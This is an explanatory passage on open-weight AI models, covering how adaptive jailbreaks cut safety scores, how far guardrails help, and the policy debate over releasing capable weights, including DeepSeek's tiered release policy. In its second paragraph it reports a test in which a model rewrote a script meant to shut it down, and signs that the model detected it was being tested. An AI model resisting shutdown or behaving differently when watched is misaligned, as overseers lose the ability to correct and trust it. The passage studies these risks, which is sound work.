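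Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Adding guardrails to the same model raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain would have offset less than half of even a 40-point drop.

In another test, the model could rewrite a script that was about to shut it down. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI often saw signs on this benchmark that the model had detected the test, which makes the comparison less reliable. A model that detects a test may behave better or worse outside it.

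The experiment also didn't test everything that attackers and providers can do. Concordia AI worked through an interface and didn't alter the weights, so its figures without guardrails are lower bounds, like CAISI's. A short evaluation can't measure what a provider achieves over months by linking suspicious requests and closing accounts. The benefit that Concordia AI measured came from software around the model, so a deployer who adds a good guard model might recover much of it. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and its isolation from other systems.

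The DeepSeek model was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five risk areas that Concordia AI examined, but it was easy to misuse without guardrails. Ranking models by capability can therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by danger.

### Should developers release capable weights?

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that if a slightly weaker model helps with everything and a stronger one refuses, attackers will use the weaker one. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". AISI doesn't go that far, and it lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting, safety research and a model that no provider can change or withdraw. But it says that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can't undo the release.

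Clem Delangue, whose company used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in, thinks defenders gain more than attackers because a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. One reason to agree is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Papadatos replies that Delangue overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Even after a flaw is repaired, it still threatens every organisation that hasn't installed the repair.

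Another reply to Delangue is that defenders can benefit from a powerful model without its weights becoming public. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before other companies had comparable models, and these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Delangue could answer that this works only for organisations the provider has chosen in advance, and that Hugging Face got no help from hosted models when it needed it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

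Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. FAR.AI's results give this argument some support, since an attacker whom Claude refuses to help can try Grok. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

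How far this argument reaches depends on what a release adds:

risk added by a release = what attackers can do after it − what they could already do

Suppose the open models already available can carry out 80 of 100 kinds of attack. Withholding a new model that can carry out those and two more would achieve little. But the first open model able to carry out 95 would add 15, so Stoica's point doesn't apply to it. Withholding that model, or keeping it behind safeguards, would give defenders time until another developer catches up, which AISI estimates would take a matter of months.

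The baseline of what attackers can already do also includes jailbreaks of hosted models, which makes an open release look less dangerous by comparison. That baseline can fall if a company such as xAI repairs its model's safeguards, because attackers then lose what they gained by jailbreaking Grok. They keep whatever the released weights can do, which is what AISI means by a persistent risk.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) rejects an American ban for a different reason, arguing that it would leave the market to Chinese models without removing any of them. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and to favor such models in some of its purchases. He also thinks China would take American safety proposals more seriously if the United States had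 leading open models that the rules would cover. The plan relies on finding safeguards that users can't easily remove. Existing methods have done poorly at this, apart from some success in keeping biology out of the training text.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best available models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in restricting such models, and Hugging Face has one in their spread. The US had not yet settled its policy on them. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

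Stoica's argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for countries to encourage open source, but in the same speech he asked them to ensure "security and controllability". China's government has not yet decided how to balance the two, writes Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to host a model no longer implies approval to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, only standard procedures apply to that area.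 If it matches the best open model, the release requires further risk reduction, tests without external filters, and approval from an ethics committee. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must also document that it stays safely below a critical level of danger.

The lowest tier follows Stoica's reasoning that a model weaker than one already available adds little. The upper tiers apply where that reasoning fails. As ChinaTechNews describes them, DeepSeek's tests without guardrails remove only the filters around the model. Unless the company also removes the model's own refusals, it will measure only a lower bound, as CAISI did.
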